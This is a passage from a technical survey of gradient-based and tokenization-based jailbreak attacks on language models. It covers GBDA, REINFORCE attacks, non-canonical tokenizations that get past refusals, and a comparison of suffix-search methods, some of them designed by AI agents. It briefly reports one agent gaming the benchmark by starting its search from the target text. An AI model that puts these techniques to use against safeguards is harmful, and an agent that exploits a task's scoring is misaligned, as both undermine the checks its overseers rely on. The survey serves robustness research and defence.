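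A low temperature removes most of the bias but makes individual gradients erratic. For example, with two equally likely tokens and a temperature of 0.01, the derivative of one token's share with respect to its logit (the unrestricted number that sets its probability) is below 0.01 in about 95% of draws. It can reach 25 when the two tokens' totals of logit plus noise nearly tie. The average, 0.25, is correct, but a search that takes a few samples per step will mostly get gradients near zero and occasionally make a very large jump.

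Experiments outside text show the same pattern. In a simulation with many steps, *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found that gradients at a temperature of 0.1 were right on average but extremely variable. At 1.0 they varied little but drifted further from the true value as the steps accumulated, and 0.5 was a reasonable compromise. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that lowering the temperature too far made gradients diverge. Even with a lower limit on the temperature, occasional gradient spikes could ruin a training run unless the experimenters clipped them. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero.

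The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax feeds the model the rounded token and uses the soft sample only to compute the gradient. The model then never receives a blend of tokens, but the gradient is still an approximation. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance for this version.

### GBDA

Guo and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax in GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack. It replaces tokens in an existing text so that a classifier mislabels it. GBDA keeps one logit for every vocabulary token at every position, and adjusts them all to minimise

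$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R)\Big],$$

where the average is over Gumbel-softmax samples.

The classifier gives label $k$ the score $\phi_k$, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term falls to zero once some wrong label scores higher than the correct one by the margin $\kappa$. NLL is the negative log-probability of the altered text under a language model, and including it keeps the text fluent. For a soft token, NLL averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the blend. $R$ is BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text. It compares tokens using vectors that depend on context and gives rare tokens more weight.

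The search starts close to the original text. Each original token gets a logit of 12 or 15 and every other token gets 0. With BERT's 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. After 100 Adam steps with ten samples each, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels. Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task, with these accuracies in percent:

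| Texts | BERT, before | BERT, after | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 99.2 | 7.1 | 99.2 | 5.2 |
| News | 95.1 | 2.5 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3 | 4.7 | 97.8 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 7.6 |

Repeated sampling makes success much easier. If one sample in twenty fools the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 does is over 99%. So an attack can succeed even when most samples fail and the distribution hasn't settled on one text.

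Guo and colleagues also optimised distributions on GPT-2 and tested the samples on a different model, BERT. The samples reduced BERT's accuracy on news to 8.8% with 107 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.6% with 357. GBDA needed only BERT's labels, not its probabilities, but its query count excludes the optimisation on GPT-2.

The evidence that GBDA preserves meaning is weaker. Sentence-encoder similarity was between 0.80 and 0.98 in the tests above, but Chiang and Lee found that such scores can stay high even when the meaning changes. One published example changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which changes the classifier's answer from "contradiction" to "entailment". The edit reverses the claim, so the new answer may well be right.

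GBDA takes about 20 seconds per text. One pass over 25,000 training reviews would take almost six days on one machine, far too slow for ordinary adversarial training. GBDA also adjusts about 7.3 million numbers for a review of 240 tokens, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

### Earlier and later versions

Three years before GBDA, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that doesn't need a new search for each text. The Gumbel Attack trains one network to choose which words to change and another to choose replacements from a fixed list, such as the 500 most common words. Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass from the classifier back to these networks. After training, attacking a text only requires running the networks once and taking their top choices.

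The Greedy Attack in the same paper tests words and replacements directly on the classifier, which it must run about 1,300 times to change two words in an average film review. With two changes, it cut the classifier's accuracy by 75%, compared with 25% for the Gumbel Attack. The Gumbel Attack is less suited to adversarial training than its speed suggests, because its networks learn the weaknesses of one fixed classifier, and adversarial training keeps changing the classifier.

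*Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) searched for sentences that make a translation system produce extremely long output. It applied Gumbel-softmax to the input tokens and drew real tokens at the end, much as GBDA does. The search gives the original token a starting value of 1 and all others −1. With 36,548 tokens, the original token starts with a probability of about 0.02%, so the search practically starts from random text.

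When the attacker could replace every token, the search produced outputs longer than 100 tokens in 10% of attacks. Random search found only three such outputs in a million tries, 10,000 for each of 100 sentences. An attacker who could choose free embeddings succeeded every time, with outputs of more than 500 tokens. Breaking the translation system was therefore much easier with free embeddings than with real tokens.

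Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, later adapted GBDA to make translations worse. They drew 100 texts per sentence and kept the one with the worst translation. This more than halved the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for 65% to 73% of sentences. Drawing the samples took 4.75 seconds, compared with 2.91 seconds for the optimisation.

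*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that imitates misspellings. To address the difference between soft and real tokens directly, the attack keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a second loss computed on the rounded tokens.

### Why it did poorly on aligned models

GBDA was much less effective on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. It performed much worse than projected gradient descent in the timed comparison, and it produced none of the strings in Zou and colleagues' exact-string test.

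Geisler and colleagues point out that a low temperature gives the samples low entropy but doesn't force or encourage the underlying distribution to have low entropy too. Suppose all 32,000 tokens are equally likely at every position. At a temperature of 0.01, nearly every soft token is close to a real one, yet each draw gives a completely different text. It would be easy to mistake the samples' low entropy for a sign that the search had settled on a particular text.

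Remaining uncertainty about which token to choose is also more harmful in a suffix attack than in an attack that swaps a few words in a review. If the best token at each of 20 suffix positions has a probability of 90%, only 12% of samples contain all 20. At 50% each, about one in a million samples does. A review attack that needs three particular swaps, each with a probability of 90%, gets all three in 73% of samples. The review attack also starts from sensible text, and many different edits may flip the label.

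I would treat this explanation as incomplete, though.

The best single text always scores at least as well as the best distribution, so a search with accurate gradients could concentrate on one text without help. In the two-token example at a temperature of 0.1, a biased gradient leaves the inferior token B with a probability of 25%, even though most samples are close to real tokens. High entropy may therefore partly result from biased gradients.

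The experiments are inconclusive. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 settings of a scheme that lowers the temperature during the search, and GBDA still did poorly, which suggests that sharper samples aren't enough. But adding an explicit entropy limit to their own method improved it only slightly. That method's simplex projection already removes most tokens, however, so there was less entropy left to reduce.

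Soft-GCG, a more recent variant, seems at first to contradict them. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, optimise a 20-token suffix with Gumbel-softmax while lowering the temperature, typically from 2.0 to 0.1. At the end they take the most probable token at each position instead of sampling. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and succeeded more often. They conclude that lowering the temperature gradually can overcome the loss from rounding.

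The speed advantage is large, but the success rates are hard to trust. Cakar and colleagues generated one suffix per configuration in their main runs and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the paper, a GCG suffix scored 76% by this measure and 0% according to two classifiers of harmful content. Requests with no suffix scored 39%.

By the same measure, Soft-GCG scored 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, which had become incoherent, 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. One of the losses Cakar and colleagues used also gives the first target token five times the weight of the others. *Claudini* removes this kind of weighting before comparing search methods, because the weighting helps with refusals in particular. Cakar and colleagues don't report the entropy of the final distributions or the loss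 before and after rounding, so their results don't show whether cooling made the distributions themselves concentrate.

### Gradients from real samples

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, avoids blends altogether. It rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ here stands for the logits and $x$ is a real text drawn from them. The attacker draws a text, scores it, and changes the logits to make that text more or less likely in proportion to its score. This needs no gradient of the model, and the estimate is unbiased.

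In the subset-sum example, suppose the attacker keeps the 14 with probability 0.95 and has swapped out the other words. The score is −1 if the 14 stays and −169 if it goes. Each draw gives an estimate of the slope with respect to the logit for keeping the 14. The 95% of draws that keep it give −0.05, which has the wrong sign, and the rest give about +160.6. The average is 7.98, exactly the true slope, whereas the slope at the average embedding had the wrong sign.

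Subtracting a baseline from the score helps without adding bias. With the average score, −9.4, as the baseline, the two estimates become 0.42 and 151.6. Both now have the correct sign and their average is still 7.98, but they remain very unequal.

The score-function estimator uses the same score for every token in a 20-token suffix, so it can penalise a good token for appearing with a bad one. Jang and colleagues note that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. In one of their tests, a network with random hidden units, each with ten possible values, predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The loss was 73.1 with the score-function estimator and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. Choosing from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is much harder than choosing from ten values. Yang and colleagues also preferred Gumbel-softmax to REINFORCE-type methods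 because it had lower variance in their experiments.

### Sampling responses instead of inputs

Geisler and several of his colleagues used REINFORCE for a different purpose in 2025. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, they sample the model's responses, not the input tokens. Instead of raising the probability of one fixed target, the attack raises the average reward that a judge model gives to the responses:

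$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{reward}(r)\big].$$

REINFORCE turns this into a weighted sum of ordinary target losses. Minimizing this sum makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The attack still has to find the input $x$ with GCG's token swaps or with projected gradient descent on soft tokens. The gradient for the input has all the problems described earlier, so the search over tokens isn't unbiased.

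The attack deliberately biases even its sampling of responses. It uses up to four: the usual target, a random response, the model's most probable response, and a harmful response if one has already appeared. On Llama 3 8B, this raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73%. Adding only the random response to the usual target gave 36%. Also adding a harmful response and evening out the response lengths gave 56%, and adding the most probable response gave the full 73%. The gain therefore came mainly from well-chosen responses rather than unbiased sampling.

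The paper also tested GCG with random swaps in place of gradient-based shortlists. Random swaps did worse under both objectives, so the gradient carries some useful information. But random swaps selected with the new objective clearly beat ordinary GCG, and the old objective's gradient worked well when candidates were selected with the new objective. In this experiment, the objective used to select candidates mattered more than how they were proposed.

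## When the tokens found cannot be typed

GCG and the methods that round soft tokens all end with a list of token IDs. Most people who use a language model can only send it text, which a tokenizer then cuts into tokens. For many lists, no text makes the tokenizer return exactly those IDs. An attack can therefore succeed in a researcher's program and fail when someone sends it as text.

### One split out of many

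Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters (strictly speaking, bytes), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters, then repeatedly applies the earliest-learned merge that fits until none does.

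With GPT-2's merges, the word "Thing" develops like this:

| Merge | Pieces |
|---|---|
| none yet | T, h, i, n, g |
| i + n | T, h, in, g |
| in + g | T, h, ing |
| h + ing | T, hing |

GPT-2 also has a token for "Th", but it learned that merge after the one for "hing". The encoder therefore forms "hing" first, which leaves no separate h to merge with the T, and the result is [T, hing].

The tokenizer of Llama 3 splits "tokenization" into [token, ization]. The tokens [token, iza, tion] are also in its vocabulary and spell the same word, but the tokenizer never splits the word that way. The split that the tokenizer returns is called canonical, and all others are non-canonical.

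A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are up to $2^{n-1}$ ways to split it, or 2,048 for the twelve letters of "tokenization". The number is lower if some pieces aren't in the vocabulary. For example, "cat" has four splits if every piece is a token, but only three if "ca" isn't.

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 ways to split "Tokens" into tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters can be split in only 32 ways, so the count presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2 puts in front of a word, which raises the limit to 64. The abstract of their paper can be split in more than $10^{267}$ ways.

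### The round-trip test

To find out whether text can produce a token sequence $s$, decode it to text and encode that text again. The sequence passes if the same tokens come back:

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(s)) = s$$

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give these examples for GPT-2:

| Before the round trip | After |
|---|---|
| [th, x] | [th, x] |
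| [th, e] | [the] |
| [tha, n, ks] | [thanks] |
| [Th, ing] | [T, hing] |
| [Th, inging] | [T, hing, ing] |

Only the first row passes. The last row shows that re-encoding can even make a sequence longer.

GCG swaps token IDs without checking spelling, so it can easily put [ing] after [Th]. When the same text is typed, the tokenizer may encode it as different tokens, which give the model different embeddings. The attack objective might then fall from −0.5 to −3.2. The set of all token sequences acts like a relaxation of the set that text can produce, and re-encoding acts like rounding, which can lower the objective.

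Sequences that pass become exponentially rarer as the length grows. Vieira and colleagues prove that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical, so each added token is another chance to fail. A suffix of 20 tokens has 19 pairs. If 95% of random pairs were canonical and failures were independent, only 38% of random suffixes of that length would pass.

The rule also makes the test fast, because swapping one token in a canonical suffix changes at most two pairs, and only those need checking. However, the proof covers only the merges. Real tokenizers first cut the text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, then merge within each chunk. Vieira and colleagues warn that a formal model may never capture every quirk of a particular program.

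Another failure occurs when a token contains only some of a character's bytes. An emoji, for example, can take four bytes. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) calls such tokens incomplete because they can't be decoded by themselves. Much software drops the stray bytes or replaces them with a placeholder character without reporting an error, so converting the tokens to text and back can lose part of the sequence. Vieira and colleagues therefore run their test on bytes.

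### Merges across the boundary

A suffix that contains [Th, ing] fails wherever it is placed, because the bad pair is inside it. But a suffix can also pass on its own and fail when it follows a prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Solve for t" and the suffix begins with the token [he]. On its own, [he] decodes to text that encodes back to [he]. After the prompt, however, the text reads "Solve for the", and GPT-2 encodes "the" and the space before it as one token, so [he] no longer appears as a separate token.

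A chat service wraps each message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If the suffix ends with a line break and the template continues with another, the tokenizer may also merge the two into one token.

A merge at the boundary can also shift tokens far away from it. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, gives the example of a tokenizer whose only rule merges two a's. It splits "aaaaaa" into [aa, aa, aa]. With one more "a" in front, the split becomes [aa, aa, aa, a], and every boundary in the original text has moved by one letter. The shift can be as long as the text. With GPT-2's merges, there is also no limit on how far text added in front can shift later boundaries, whereas text added at the end can affect at most the last 129 bytes. (This analysis leaves out the cutting into chunks, which should contain most shifts in practice.)

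Long shifts don't make the failure harder to detect. In the example, the search produces [a, aa, aa, aa], and the first pair fails because "aaa" encodes as [aa, a]. Checking the pairs that straddle the boundaries is therefore enough to detect a merge there, but finding the tokens the model will receive requires encoding the whole prompt.

### Filtering and re-encoding

The usual remedy is to discard candidates that change when they are decoded to text and tokenized again, before running the model on them. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open implementation of GCG, does this by default. It also excludes tokens with non-ASCII characters unless the user allows them, which avoids most problems with partial characters.

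Another option is to decode each candidate, encode the complete prompt again, and score the resulting tokens. Every score is then for a prompt that a person can type, and the search discards no candidates. But swapping one token may change several tokens or the length of the suffix after re-encoding, as with [Th, inging]. The gradient's prediction is then for a different change from the one the search tests.

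Both remedies work only if they account for the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, describes earlier programs that check the suffix in isolation and so miss merges across its boundaries. Its own filter encodes the whole conversation, including the template, and compares the result with the tokens from the search.

The toolbox's developers compared the two kinds of filter on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates in total. The full check rejected 56.4% of the candidates and the filter in nanoGCG rejected 54.7%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which the paper rounds to 2%. With 250 candidates per run, this averages about four additional rejections per run, which helps explain why the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were unreachable.

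More than half of the candidates fail either way. If GCG proposes 512 swaps per step and 43.6% pass, about 223 remain to be tested. The same rate gives a rough idea of how rare typable suffixes are. If each swap changes two pairs and pairs pass independently, each new pair passes about two thirds of the time, so a suffix of 20 random tokens would pass about once in 2,700 tries.

The filter was one of several corrections to tokenization, and others fixed misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers. Together they raised GCG's measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, although the weights, requests and attack algorithm stayed the same. The reported gain doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

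The models hadn't changed, so the attacks that succeeded only after these corrections had failed earlier because of faulty testing, not because the models were robust. The uncorrected programs therefore overestimated robustness. A success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and a bug in the attack lowers it further.

An unfiltered search can make attacks look more or less successful than they should, depending on how the tester runs them. If the tester feeds the token numbers straight into the model, an attack that nobody could type counts as a success. If the tester types the text, the same attack may fail even though the search could have found one that can be typed. The appropriate success rate depends on what the attacker can send. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any token sequence. Some hosted models also accept token numbers, and OpenAI's reference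 for its older completions interface lists three that accept arrays of them as well as text. Most chat services accept only text.

In adversarial training, if users can only send text, a search that doesn't fully check whether its tokens can be typed will waste part of the training on inputs users can't produce. But those inputs are real threats if the developer publishes the weights.

### Searching over splits of a fixed text

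The attacker can also keep the text fixed and search over the ways to split it into tokens. Every split spells exactly the same text, so a person would give them all the same label. Unlike with word substitution, no one has to check that the meaning has survived.

The set is too large to search exhaustively unless the text is short. A computer can easily count its members by going through the string from left to right and adding up the ways to reach each position. Finding the best member is much harder. Geh and colleagues (2024) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any split of a given string has a probability above a given threshold under a language model.

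The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT in which the splits encode the variables. For example, each "ab" in "ababab" could stand for one variable, with [ab] for true and [a, b] for false. The string then has eight splits, one for each assignment of the three variables. The model in the proof gives a split a high enough probability only if its assignment satisfies the formula.

The problem is easy for a model in which each token depends only on the one before it. A computer can then work through the string and keep only the best split that ends in each token. In a language model, every token's probability depends on all the earlier ones, so the best split of the beginning may turn out to be a poor start for the rest. (*Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (2024) concerns a different task, which is designing a tokenizer that compresses a collection of texts.)

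An attacker would naturally maximize the probability of a target response rather than that of the split itself. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) says only that a similar problem is NP-hard. The same encoding should also work for the attacker's objective, with a model that makes the target likely only when the splits represent a satisfying assignment.

A target response can also be split into tokens in many ways, and its full probability is the sum over all of them. A companion result to the 2024 proof shows that computing this sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The attack objective includes only the canonical split. This seems to lose little, because in tests on three models the estimated sum was usually very close to the canonical split's probability.

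There are exceptions, though. For the string "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split [Hyp, nop, atu, rist] had 0.04% of the probability, while [Hyp, no, patu, rist] had 99.5%.

### A local search and what it found

*Adversarial Tokenization* uses local search to approximate the best split. It measures the distance from one split to another by counting the tokens added, not those removed. Going from [token, ization] to [token, iza, tion] removes one token and adds two, so the distance is 2. The search needs no gradient. At each step, it runs the model on all the neighbouring splits and moves to the one that makes the target response most probable.

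The paper states that such steps can connect any two splits of a text. BPE made every longer token by merging two shorter ones, so the search can split tokens, down to single characters if necessary, and then merge back up. As printed, however, the definition of neighbours requires a distance of exactly 2, which excludes merging two tokens into one, a distance of 1. For the two-letter string "ab", the search could then go from [ab] to [a, b] but not back. The claim holds if neighbours are at a distance of at most 2.

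The experiments used small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. On a set of 15 questions, accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved away from the canonical one, so the models could still interpret most unusual splits. But refusals were less reliable. The search found splits that got the models to answer harmful requests they mostly refused in the canonical form, although the text was identical. On average, the search did better than GCG on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 with all three collections of requests, and worse on Gemma 2.

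Geh and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because pretraining covers so much text that the model also learns what unusual splits mean, whereas safety training is much smaller and uses only canonical splits. They don't test this explanation directly.

The attack requires access to the model's probabilities and an interface that accepts token numbers. By definition, every split except the canonical one fails the round trip, so GCG's filter would discard everything this search finds. A service can block the attack by accepting only text, or by decoding and re-encoding the tokens it receives, but neither measure protects a model whose weights are public.

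Re-encoding can also lose information, because different token numbers can decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, both 330 and 235317 decode to "q". *Adversarial Tokenization* counts 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Many of the Llama 3 pairs may come from incomplete tokens that all decode to the same placeholder character, since about 790 such tokens would produce that many pairs.

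### Random splits do much less harm

A search looks for the worst split, but a typical one is far less damaging. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models randomly split versions of 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average share of their ordinary performance that the models kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
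| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A different tokenization sometimes even improved performance. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives a number such as 1000000 as [100, 000, 0]. When the digits were grouped from the right, as [1, 000, 000], its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These results are compatible with *Adversarial Tokenization*, because the worst split can be much worse than the average over random splits. The random test also leaves out many splits, since Zheng and colleagues only cut canonical tokens into smaller ones. For example, Llama 3 splits "penguin" into [p, enguin]. Further cuts cannot produce [peng, uin], because "peng" crosses the boundary after the p.

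The robustness appears during instruction tuning. Given text split into characters, models that had only been pretrained often produced misspelled nonsense, such as "haviin" for "having". Zheng and colleagues argue that both kinds of model treat the unusual splits as misspellings. A pretrained model continues the text in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model answers in its own style.

The findings for English don't hold for every language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main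 comparison, partly because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split them.

### Training on random splits

A developer can replace the search for the worst split with random sampling, which adds almost no computation to training. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested this mainly on puzzles about the letters in words. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on canonical splits lost 29.8% of its accuracy on splits drawn uniformly at random. Fine-tuning on random splits made its accuracy almost constant across amounts of splitting, without lowering it on canonically split text.

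The way the developer draws the training splits affects the result. StochasTok, an earlier method, repeatedly picks a token and cuts it in two. Like the cuts in *Broken Tokens?*, this can't produce [peng, uin], and it produces some splits more often than others. Training on StochasTok's splits helped with random splits at test time. But when Steger and colleagues used a local search to find bad splits, accuracy dropped significantly, and models trained on uniformly drawn splits stayed more accurate.

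In the HotFlip experiments, by contrast, training on random character changes gave almost no protection against changes found by search. One likely reason for the difference is that a random typo rarely resembles the few changes that fool a classifier, while a random split causes much of the damage that a search over splits can do. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models are very different, and because Steger and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

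Random splits can help even without training. Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters ten solved examples before each question. On the letter puzzles, its accuracy on heavily split questions was 72.3% when the examples had canonical splits and 80.7% when they were also split at random.

Ghosh and Jyothi also found that fine-tuning on several splits of each text made models more robust, and that training on English text alone improved robustness in other languages. Sampling a systematic range of splits worked best overall.

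## The approximations compared at equal computing cost

Published comparisons of these search methods are hard to combine because each paper uses its own budget, targets and tuning. Geisler and colleagues gave every method 60 seconds per prompt, while Biswas and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, which favours methods whose steps take more computation. *Claudini* compares 33 published methods more evenly, using the same task and the same amount of arithmetic for each.

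### One task and one budget

Each method must find 15 suffix tokens that make a model write ten randomly drawn target tokens. Each run may use up to $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The paper counts two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. With seven billion parameters and 25 tokens, a forward pass takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the limit allows about 286,000 forward passes.

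This much computation allows about 555 steps of GCG, which runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes per step. It allows about 71,000 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on token probabilities, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per step. On a model with two billion parameters, the same amount of computation allows 3.5 times as many steps of either method.

Because the targets are random, the results reflect how well each method searches. *Claudini* also removes components that help only against refusals, such as penalties for typical refusal phrases, and gives every method the same loss. The targets in the final test were not used to tune or design the methods. Two of the five models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, also first appear in this test.

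The paper's formula sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but the reported values must be averages per token. Even a uniform guess over 32,000 tokens would have a summed loss of about 104, and no method in the results exceeds 25. A loss of 4.43 therefore means a target token typically gets a probability of about 1.2%.

| Search method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average loss |
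|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM | 2.15 | 4.38 | 3.41 | 4.05 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 1.78 | 5.04 | 4.15 | 7.62 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 1.88 | 6.04 | 3.54 | 7.12 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 0.27 | 4.25 | 6.63 | 8.62 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | 6.47 | 13.87 | 7.55 | 11.67 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 7.08 | 13.36 | 12.15 | 11.17 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 3.66 | 17.12 | 10.86 | 11.98 | 12.45 | 11.21 |

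The best published method, I-GCG with LSGM, is GCG with rescaled gradients. GCG, PGD and ADC (the relaxation that tightens as its loss falls) are tied, since their average losses differ by 0.04 while the losses on individual targets typically vary by one to three points. This fits the small difference that Geisler and colleagues found between PGD and GCG after 60 seconds, but not their claim that PGD can be up to ten times as fast. However, methods that use the same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time, because a graphics processor can test GCG's 512 candidates in parallel, whereas PGD's steps have to run one after another.

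AutoPrompt trails GCG by almost five points, which supports Zou and colleagues' claim that considering every position at each step matters. GBDA and PEZ do about as badly as a uniform guess, which would have a loss of 10.4 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 12.5 with one of 256,000. Faster-GCG also averages a loss of about 10.8, even though its distance penalty made the gradient's ranking of swaps much more accurate in its paper.

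The averages don't show how much results differ between models. ADC has the lowest loss of all 33 methods on Gemma-2-2B, the third lowest on Llama-3-8B, and the fifteenth lowest on Qwen-2.5-7B. A paper that tested ADC and GCG on only one of these models could have found either method clearly better, depending on the model. The extra steps on Gemma-2-2B may help ADC, but they can't fully explain its low loss there, because GCG gets them too and improves much less.

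### How much tuning changes

These results use each method's published settings. *Claudini* also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that proposes new settings based on earlier results. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the paper reports held-out results for the twelve that did best.

Tuning lowered GCG's loss on all five models, from an average of 4.43 to 3.26. Tuned GCG is level with the best published method at its default settings, and on Llama-2-7B its loss of 3.05 is the lowest of any method in the comparison. A new variant that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore be no better than GCG after a few days of tuning.

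Tuning on one model can also worsen results on another. ADC improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B but worsened from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B, which raised its average to 6.03. The tuned results don't include PGD, GBDA or PEZ, so the comparison can't show whether PGD and GCG would still tie after equal tuning.

### Search methods designed by AI

An AI agent wrote the algorithms with the lowest losses in the comparison. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the published methods. The agent then repeatedly wrote a new search method as a program, ran it on training targets, and used the result to choose the next change. About 100 rounds produced two methods with an average held-out loss of 1.85, or a typical probability of 16% per target token.

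One of these two, version 82, combines three existing ideas:

1. The search is a relaxation of the ADC type, which optimises several soft suffixes at once from different random starts.
2. The loss is the sum over these restarts. ADC normally uses the average.
3. During the backward pass, the method shrinks the gradient at every normalisation layer by a constant factor $\gamma$ below 1. This is the LSGM technique, which the best published method also uses.

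Summing the loss over the $K$ restarts, instead of averaging it, keeps $K$ from affecting the step size. With an average, each restart receives $1/K$ of its own gradient, so reducing $K$ from 16 to 6 at the same learning rate makes every step 2.7 times as large. Summing makes tuning easier, but it doesn't give the search a new ability. In a closely related version whose settings are printed in the paper, the agent chose a learning rate of 10 with the summed loss. ADC's default is 160 with an average over 16 restarts, which also comes to 10 per restart.

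That version has six restarts, which leaves more of the budget for each. If every step also tests the rounded suffixes, the budget allows about 12,000 steps per restart with six restarts and 4,500 with sixteen.

The rescaled gradients seem to matter more. In a transformer, each layer adds the output of a branch to a vector that otherwise passes through unchanged. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through these branches, and rescaling multiplies the contribution of a path that crosses $k$ branches by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.85$, a path through one branch keeps 85% of its contribution and a path through ten keeps about 20%, so the search relies more on paths that cross few branches. Rescaling deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate, but the search still judges suffixes by their true loss.

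An earlier version with rescaled gradients and the ordinary averaged loss already reached 1.88, compared with 4.47 for plain ADC, though some of that improvement came from tuning. Rescaling doesn't help every search. When the agent added it to PGD, the training loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 8.66, no better than plain PGD's held-out loss of 7.12.

The AI-designed methods aren't the best on every model. Version 82 reaches 0.27 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.77 on Llama-3-8B, but it does worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B (4.49) and worse than plain ADC on Gemma-2-2B (1.41). A second agent, based on Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination of ADC and rescaled gradients in a separate run, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky sequence of experiments.

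The agent gave ADC fewer restarts, but GCG may benefit from more. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced one GCG run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, keeping the total at 500. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate on harmful requests rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain comes from a new rule for choosing suffixes, which gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. Still, restarting makes sense for GCG because its results vary a lot from run to run.

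### What the losses leave out

The best possible loss is unknown for most of these models, so a loss in this test doesn't show how far a suffix is from the best one. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, putting the target itself into the suffix gives a close estimate of the best possible loss. Only one agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did this, with a program that starts the search from the target tokens. Its average held-out loss was 0.04. The researchers excluded the program from the main comparison because it exploits the task rather than improving the search.

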